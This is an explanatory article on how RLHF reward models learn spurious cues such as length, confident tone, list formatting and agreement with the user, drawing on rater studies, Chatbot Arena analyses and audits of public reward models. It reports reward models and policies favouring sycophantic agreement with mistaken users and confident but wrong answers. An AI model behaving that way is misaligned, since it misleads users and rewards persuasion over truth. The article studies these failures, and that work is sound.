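# Spurious features learned by reward models from human preference data

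## How does a reward model learn from human choices, and when is a feature spurious?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of its answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a single score. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. RLHF is used for qualities that no program can check directly, such as helpfulness or clarity, but the score is only a proxy for human judgement. A reward model can learn to give higher scores for length, a confident tone or agreement with the user because the chosen answers often had these properties, even where they add nothing to the answer. Researchers call such properties spurious features.

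### From a choice to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the pipeline in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yielded preference pairs, which consist of a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. To build the reward model, the researchers removed the fine-tuned model's last layer, which produces the next word, and trained the network to output a single number instead. In the third step, they used that number as the reward in reinforcement learning.

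A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the log odds of being chosen. Training lowers the average, over all preference pairs, of

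loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Any property of the text that helps predict the choice lowers the loss, and the loss gives no other basis for favouring one property over another.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to that prompt changes no probability. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they show that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same best policy. So a score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a piece of tax advice does not mean that the poem is the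 better answer. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that Bradley-Terry gives the probability that people prefer one answer, not how much they prefer it. A large reward gap can therefore come from a tiny improvement. Correcting one glaring spelling mistake, for example, might win 95% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.9.

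### From a score to a policy

The language model that writes the answers is the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an answer that the policy π writes and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

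π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

If the reference policy writes two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the best policy at β = 1 writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often, which matches the 73-to-27 split among raters. The ratio is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The policy can thus come to write one answer almost every time when only a mild majority of raters preferred it, whatever property earned the extra point. Ranking answers correctly is therefore not enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still produce different policies.

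A simpler way to use the score is best-of-N, which samples N answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied this procedure to summaries and calls it "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". Only the order of the scores determines which answer is kept.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does not train a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above so that the reward becomes β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which acts as an implicit reward, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels in the difference between two answers' scores, so the Bradley-Terry loss can train the policy directly on preference pairs. Because DPO still learns from the same choices through the same loss, a cue that predicts those choices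 can enter the policy directly.

### The intervention test

A cue is any observable property of an answer, such as its length, tone, bullet points, or agreement with what the user already thinks. A cue is a spurious feature if it predicts which answer people chose, but changing the cue while keeping the content the same does not make the answer better.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, base their theory on a similar test. They divide an answer's features into causal ones, which carry its real usefulness, and spurious ones, and they assume that changing only the spurious features leaves human preferences unchanged. Taken literally, this assumption is too strong, and it fits poorly with the paper's own example of where spurious features come from, which is annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers when the content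 is equally good. It is more useful to follow their explanation of the definition, which is that a feature is spurious because it should not determine what the policy does, even if it can influence annotators. The test therefore has to be about the quality of the answer rather than which answer people would pick.

Lamparth and colleagues use a statistical definition that does not require editing answers. It assumes a fixed collection of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution, and a list of features to measure. A feature is spurious if it does not help predict an answer's true quality once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. This definition is weaker than the causal one because whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which features are listed and which answers are in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues regard the causal definition as the basic one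 and the statistical definition as its "identifiable shadow".

The intervention test and the statistical definition can disagree about whether length is spurious. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level and gets the figure, followed by four sentences that restate it. Deleting those four sentences would take nothing away from the answer, so length is spurious here by the intervention test. The statistical definition agrees if its list of features includes some measure of correctness and completeness. If the list includes only length and tone, and the longer answers in the collection also tend to be more complete, length will predict quality and count as relevant.

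Now suppose a user asks how to contest an insurer's refusal to pay. A good answer needs the deadlines, the documents and the order of the steps. Shortening it to the length of the boiling-point answer would remove some of that content, and the test requires the content to stay fixed. Edits that meet this requirement only tighten or loosen the wording, and looser wording does not help the user. Strictly speaking, length still does not make the answer good, but on this prompt it is a fair sign that the answer contains what the user needs.

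The statistical definition works less well in the second case. It assumes that nearly every answer could have a counterpart that differs in length but matches it on all other features. When no short answer is complete, that assumption fails, and the definition classifies length as spurious because there is nothing to compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, illustrate the problem with the same two features, noting that complete answers usually need elaboration, so few answers are both complete and succinct.

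Length is therefore a partially informative cue, since it indicates quality for some prompts but not for others. Some papers classify cues without regard to the prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists response length among the factors with no causal influence on the true reward. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines causal attributes as those that depend on the question and the answer together, and spurious attributes as those that depend on the answer alone. Length counts as spurious under this definition because one can count an answer's words without reading the question, but whether those words were needed depends on both the question and the answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's treatment is more accurate. In their example, the ideal conciseness of an answer differs between a summary and a piece of creative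 writing, and the reward depends on the distance from that ideal.

Lamparth and colleagues count comprehensiveness as a direct contribution of length, which makes length a relevant feature under their definition. They accept that their framework will therefore miss some failures. Whether comprehensiveness belongs to "length" or to "content" is partly a matter of labels, but a single weight for length will be wrong for some prompts either way. Suppose half of all prompts are hard and the longer answer is better on 80% of them, while on the easy half length has no bearing on quality. If raters always choose the better answer, the longer one wins 65% of all pairs, and a reward model that treated length the same on every prompt would learn a reward gap of about 0.6 in its favour. The right gap is 0 on the easy prompts and about 1.4 on the hard ones.

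### Raters' taste and the model's excess

A cue can wrongly affect a reward model's score in two ways. Raters may prefer the cue itself, for example by picking the longer of two answers with the same content. Or the reward model may give the cue more weight than the raters do.

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that scores the longer answer 0.4 higher has reproduced their preference accurately. This is not a statistical error, so better fitting would not remove the bias; one would have to change the instructions, the raters or the labels, or correct the score afterwards. A reward model that scores the longer answer 1 point higher predicts that 73% of raters will choose it, and the excess over 60% comes from training. Accuracy on new choices by the same raters can reveal only this excess, because reproducing the raters' own bias counts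 as accurate. To tell the two faults apart, one has to measure what raters prefer when content is equal.

Raters also disagree with each other. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed 72.6% of the time, so another rater would have chosen differently in more than a quarter of cases. When two answers are close in content, even a slight shared preference for a cue may decide which one raters choose.

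### What comparisons cannot settle

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out when human choices reveal which features matter. They treat the data like a medical trial, in which the pair of answers is the treatment and the choice is the outcome. The recorded choices identify the true score difference between two answers if three conditions hold. First, the recorded choice must be the one the rater would make when shown that pair. Second, no hidden factor may influence both which pairs a rater sees and what the rater prefers. Third, every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing. Since no dataset covers all possible texts, the third condition has to apply to combinations of features instead, such as complete and short, complete and long, or incomplete and short.

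In ordinary preference data, features often vary together, which makes it hard to tell which one led people to choose an answer. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as a times its content plus b times its length, and the chosen answer in every training pair has one more unit of each than the rejected one. Then any a and b that add up to 1, such as a = 1, b = 0 or a = 0, b = 1, give a gap of 1 on every pair, so they predict the same choices and have the same loss. But if someone pads an answer by one unit of length without adding content, the first model gives the padded version a 50% chance of being chosen over the original, while the second gives it a 73% chance. Lamparth and colleagues connect this ambiguity with the fact that comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. That shift is harmless by itself because it changes neither the preferences nor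 the best policy. The harm comes from features that always vary together in the training data.

In practice the correlation is seldom perfect, so with unlimited data a reward model could in principle separate the features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much a strong correlation hurts reward models trained on finite data. They took answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated choices from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data and tested the reward models on pairs where the correlation was negative.

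| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data barely changes, while accuracy on the reversed pairs falls by almost seven points. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is the realistic one. However, a gap of nearly five points exists even with no correlation in training, so the correlation explains only part of the shortfall. Both features are also real components of quality in this set-up, so neither is strictly spurious. The experiment tests how well training divides the credit between them.

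Hidden differences between raters can cause similar problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon. From the pooled choices, we can't tell whether jargon suits the topic or the person asking. They simulated a more extreme version with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which responses to one set of prompts were judged for helpfulness and responses to another for harmlessness. They gave their reward models the rater's objective as an input. When each objective appeared with only one type of prompt in training, all three model designs scored just under 55% on examples that combined an objective with the other type of prompt, where guessing would score 50%.

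More choices of the same kind would not have helped there, because the missing combinations never occur. The information has to come from elsewhere. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want data collection to vary features deliberately instead of using whatever pairs users happen to produce. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which works with simulated robot tasks, adds the rater's reason to the choice. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) gives conditions for recovering the non-spurious part of an answer, whether or not a stand-in for the spurious variables has been measured. Those conditions rest on assumptions about how the data arose, which the choices alone do not supply.

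## Do human raters favour long, confident and agreeable answers?

People who compare answers tend to pick the longer, more confident and more agreeable one. But most of the evidence comes from answers that differ in many ways at once, so raters may partly be choosing better content. In a 2025 experiment that changed one feature at a time, raters did not generally prefer answers with the added feature, although they did prefer lists.

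### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the labels themselves. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features. It judged, for example, which answer was more truthful, more assertive, friendlier, or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

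P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 for a tie, and α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted list of features in place of the reward model. The regression was Bayesian. It started from the assumption that each weight is probably close to zero and produced a range of plausible values for each. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

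With the other features equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a regression weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also helped, so a true but unwelcome answer gained from being true and lost from disagreeing with the user. Belief-matching stayed near the top when Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression without a sixth of the data or without one of the features, though assertiveness overtook it in some runs.

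The regression probably overstates how much raters like answers that agree with them or with other people. Its agreement feature covers the user's preferences as well as beliefs, so giving a vegetarian the vegetarian recipes they asked for counts as more agreeable. GPT-4 also judged truthfulness from the conversation alone. If those judgements are noisy, the regression gives truthfulness too little weight and attributes some of its effect to correlated features, likely including agreement, since users are often right. The checklist includes conciseness and rigour but not word count, so length may also influence several of the weights.

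In another experiment, the same team collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they paired an answer that agreed with the user with one that explained the mistake. To make the agreeing answers as convincing as possible, they instructed a language model to deceive and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowd workers judged each pair without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true.

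The reward model used to train Claude 2 was tested on the same kinds of answer. It preferred the agreeing answer 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare denial such as "That seems wrong to me." When the alternative was a correction with an explanation, it usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. The 95% figure is weak evidence of sycophancy, because the agreeing answer was a persuasive paragraph and the denial was a single line that gave the user no information. The 45% figure is more worrying, but it is based on only about 30 claims. One of them, "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", is arguable rather than false, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true.

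The crowd workers were also not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so an agreeing answer did not flatter them. The experiment therefore measures whether people can recognise a well-argued falsehood, but not whether they would choose one because it confirms what they already think.

### Confidence

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the answers and another marked errors. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate how often each type of error actually occurred. The table leaves out answers that refused the request, because the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

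| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowd | Factual errors found by researchers | Misstatements of the prompt found by crowd | Misstatements of the prompt found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers but at only 9% of that rate in authoritative ones, even though their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

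The hidden instructions also affected length. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. That helps explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but it cannot explain why the crowd found more. The researchers' percentages are also imprecise. With 300 answers spread over five instructions (the other two varied how complex the language was), each instruction has about 60 answers, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The large gap between the crowd and the researchers for authoritative answers is the most reliable result.

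Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality ratings rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. They note that the cause could run either way, since a good answer may come across as more confident. When they regressed quality ratings on ten types of error, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. Training on such ratings can therefore make answers more persuasive without making them more correct.

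Asking raters about accuracy separately does not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed some raters an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, neither of which depends on the prompt. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgements. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each dimension separately made the language models' evaluations more accurate but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'.

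### Length and formatting

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the most direct recent figures on length. Scale AI runs a chat application that occasionally shows users two anonymous answers side by side and asks which they prefer. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the side of the screen makes no difference, the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.2. A 2,000-token difference is extreme, however, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked longer answers only up to the point where the answers became repetitive.

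Such preferences can change which language model looks best. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, vote between two anonymous answers and so produce a ranking of language models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation behind the site, estimated how far style had shaped that ranking. The standard method gives each model a strength β and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. LMSYS added style to the formula:

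P(A over B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

Here z stands for the differences in style between the two answers and γ for the weights of those differences. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both answers, then rescaled. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter a lot when the other answer has 20 tokens and hardly at all when it has 500. The other style features were the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

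Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If z is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added length to the formula, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because answers with lists are longer.

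Controlling for style moved several models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Ranks can make small differences in score look large. Five models shared sixth place in the original ranking, so a modest change in score could move a model several places. Still, style clearly raised the positions of GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini and lowered those of the two Claude models.

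The pattern persisted with later models. When Scale AI controlled for length in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Raters also favoured a positive tone. In a 2025 follow-up on Chatbot Arena votes, Arena had a language model classify the tone of each answer and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

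None of these regressions isolates the effect of a cue, because they control for which models wrote the two answers but not for what the answers said. A model may write more when it has more to contribute, and the effect of the better content is then counted as an effect of length. LMSYS points out that writing out reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct, and proposes randomised trials to settle the question. In Scale AI's results, users favoured answers that took longer to load. The votes alone can't show whether people take a delay as a sign of careful thought or slow models write better answers in ways that the other variables miss.

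### Changing one cue at a time

A better test gives raters two versions of the same answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one of these cues, then rewrote the result to remove it. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. Each cue had 100 pairs, and the majority of three judgements decided each pair.

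Raters chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. Across the five cues, the average correlation between having more of a cue and being chosen was −0.12, meaning raters slightly disliked the cues. Reward models favoured the same cues much more than raters did.

Lists were the exception. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 ordinary preference pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference datasets used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list-style formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, lists were associated with being chosen substantially more strongly than in Skywork, and jargon less strongly. Ordinary pairs can therefore understate a real preference, or suggest one that mostly reflects something else.

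With only 100 pairs, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 60%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for sycophancy. The raters had also passed a screening test and had to justify each choice in detail, so they were probably more careful than people using a chat application. The rewriting also didn't keep the content exactly the same. In the paper's example of padding, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds the new information that one should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, and puts the rest in heavier prose. Raters who disliked the long version may have been reacting to its prose rather than its length.

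### When is it reasonable to prefer the cue?

Raters sometimes have good reason to favour an answer for its style or tone. A textbook on RLHF published by Manning argues that style is closely tied to the information it conveys, and that people get value from a model that is more fun to use. In Chatbot Arena votes, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted. A reward model that penalised negative tone everywhere would score answers to these prompts incorrectly.

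One way to sort the cases is to ask whether people would stand by their choice if they knew everything relevant about both answers. Someone who prefers a recipe in numbered steps would still prefer it, but someone who chose an answer because it stated a medicine dose confidently would change their mind on learning that the dose was wrong.

Whether raters favour longer answers depends on the prompt, as with the insurance and boiling-point questions. Style control cannot account for these differences within a category because it applies one weight for length to all the category's votes. The choice of category can matter a good deal. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th on all prompts, but from 14th to 7th on the prompts LMSYS classed as hard.

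A confident answer is useful when the model knows the subject. In an example from Hosking and colleagues, a model asked about making sloe gin said it knew little about it and suggested a recipe website when instructed to be cautious, but gave a recipe when instructed to be authoritative. A rater who prefers the recipe is choosing the more useful answer, and users who want a direct reply have good reason to mark down needless hedging. However, a confident tone was no evidence of accuracy in this experiment, where the researchers found factual errors in 24.6% of authoritative answers and 12.5% of cautious ones.

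Agreement is legitimate when the user is right. If someone asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, a good answer agrees that it does and explains why. Detecting sycophancy in preference data therefore requires separating the pairs in which the user is right from those in which the user is wrong, and checking whether raters still favour agreement when the user is wrong. The regression by Sharma and colleagues pools the two groups, and their misconception experiment covers only users who are wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues used prompts that express an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. These prompts have no correct answer, so the even split among their raters does not show how people would choose when agreeing with the user means saying something false.

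## What do current reward models reward?

Recent reward models favour long answers much less than older ones did, and some penalise padded answers so heavily that a wrong answer scores higher. Recent models still score confident answers above hedged ones, and they often give the higher score to an answer that repeats a user's mistake. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five public reward models for these and other cues in *One Bias After Another*.

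Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose members share a training procedure but start from different language models. The one built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 led the public ranking with 89.4% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores a good answer above one or more worse ones. The family's two Qwen-based models scored 85.4% (8 billion parameters) and 69.8% (0.6 billion), and a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI scored 79.8%. The fifth, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, is built on an older language model, DeBERTa, and scored 26.4%.

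Most of the audit uses questions with a known right answer, so a cue's harm is visible whenever it makes a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one. The questions come from GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BIG-bench (a mixture of tasks).

### Length

Early reward models gave higher scores to longer answers. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained one on HH-RLHF and used it to score 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned language model. The scores rose strongly with length, but they did not hold content fixed, so the longer answers may have scored higher partly because they were better.

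Fein and colleagues separated length from correctness by using three solutions to each GSM8K problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted every problem over 100 trials, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). Llama then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long with the same final answer, which raised its average length to 477 words. Each reward model compared each correct version with the incorrect solution. If length did not affect the scores, both versions would beat the incorrect solution equally often.

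| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when the two were about equally long, and it appeared to succeed with verbose correct solutions only because they were longer. The test includes no verbose wrong solutions, but DeBERTa would presumably score those highly as well. The four newer models are instead biased against longer solutions. The AllenAI model scored a padded correct solution above a shorter wrong one only slightly more than half the time.

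Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which their developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. That explanation is plausible, but the audit cannot confirm it without a version of the same model trained without the curation.

Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since a school maths problem doesn't need a 477-word solution, but the penalty can wrongly outweigh correctness. Part of the drop may also reflect real mistakes in the longer solutions. Fein and colleagues checked the answers of the short solutions but describe no check after the rewriting, and an 8-billion-parameter model may introduce mistakes when it triples the length of a solution.

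Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, every model still tended to score longer answers higher, so the reversal does not extend to length in general. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. These pooled figures are hard to interpret because scores are not comparable across prompts and some prompts call for longer answers.

Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids both problems. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 answers from a small Llama model to each of 512 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.17 for DeBERTa, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the Skywork models, and −0.06 for the AllenAI model. They also compared 64 ordinary attempts at each of 807 GSM8K problems, where the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.03 for all four newer models.

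The newer models penalise deliberately padded maths solutions, but their scores hardly vary with normal differences in length. The penalty may come more from the padded style than from the number of words.

### Hedging and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat hedging by phrasing the same answer in two ways, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." They argue that a reward model that can answer the question should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged incorrect answer, and a direct incorrect answer.

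None of the five models came close to this order. Hedging the correct answer while leaving the incorrect one direct lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and was 27.1 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2.

That leading model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct incorrect one in 66.8% of cases on PlausibleQA. On the other three benchmarks it did worse than the 50% expected by chance, with 46.3% on MMLU, 43.0% on BIG-bench and 26.5% on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

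Hedging also failed to raise the scores of wrong answers, where it is most appropriate. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version in at most 10% of cases on any benchmark, and 0.7% on the maths questions. The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

For some models, the penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether they could answer the question. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked incorrectly. An almost fixed penalty does the most harm on hard questions, where a careful answer ought to admit doubt. Suppose hedging lowers a score by 2 points. A hedged correct answer still wins on an easy question, where the correct answer leads by 5 points before hedging, but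 it loses to a direct wrong answer on a hard question, where the lead is only 1 point.

The test used a single stock hedge in very short answers, so it made up a large share of the text. One cautious sentence in a page of explanation might lower the reward much less.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. They added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. An instruction before the prompt explained the 0 to 10 scale. They drew the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, and compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in this line.

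Leng and colleagues ran the test on ArmoRM, a separate reward model, and on Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model that has an implicit reward because it was trained with DPO. Both consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the original answer was chosen or rejected. In another version of the test, they attached a low confidence rating to the chosen answer and a high one to the rejected answer. Both models then scored the rejected answer higher much more often than they had without the ratings.

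A rejected answer isn't always wrong, so high confidence in it isn't always misplaced. One rejected answer in the experiment briefly but sensibly describes how to detail a car, and a confidence of 2 out of 10 would be too low for it. The result is worrying because the preference for high confidence was so uniform. At least the plainly wrong answers should have scored higher with low confidence.

Leng and colleagues also point out that preference datasets generally don't contain prompts that ask for a confidence score or answers that state one. The reward models are therefore very unlikely to have learned this preference from such examples. It probably carries over from confident wording in ordinary answers, or from the language model the reward model was built on.

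Fein and colleagues adapted the test to check whether the confidence a reward model favours matches its own accuracy. They replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high" because they had found that some models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded which label gave the correct answer its highest score, and whether the model picked that answer when the options had no labels. A well-calibrated model would favour "high" mainly on questions it gets right. Even in the best model, the two measures were only loosely related. The rank correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for the AllenAI model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the larger and smaller Qwen-based models, and zero for DeBERTa.

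### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that the reward model behind Claude 2 sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood to a correction. Fein and colleagues looked for the same fault using questions with one right answer. They added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X") and checked which option scored highest. They kept only the questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, because following the user is defensible when the model cannot work out the answer itself.

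| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally, the middle column would be 0% and the last column 100%. The last column also checks how stable the scores are. DeBERTa originally chose the right answer to all of its questions, but switched away from it in about 40% of cases when the user supported it. Almost any added sentence seems to change its choice, so its 63.3% is not a clean measure of sycophancy. Some of its original correct choices were probably also due to chance. The AllenAI model rarely switched away from a right answer that the user supported, so its 58.3% is much better evidence that agreement itself raises the score.

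The rates also vary with the subject. The AllenAI model sided with a mistaken user on 75.6% of the maths questions but on 26.5% of those from PlausibleQA. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the rates were 51.0% and 11.7% respectively. The higher rates on maths may seem surprising, since a maths problem leaves no room for opinion, and the audit does not explain them.

Following the user can also correct a reward model's own errors. On questions the AllenAI model got wrong on its own, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer in 70% to 96% of cases, depending on the benchmark. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the range was 27% to 50%. The AllenAI model's accuracy therefore depends more on whether the user is right. Which model is better in practice depends on how often users are right about questions that are difficult for the model, which the audit did not measure.

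### Answer order and familiar style

The order of the options in a question also affects the scores. Fein and colleagues put the correct option in each position from A to D and measured accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first option over the last. When they listed the options in a sentence instead, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths questions still differed by 24.3 points between the first and last positions, but its accuracy on BIG-bench did not differ.

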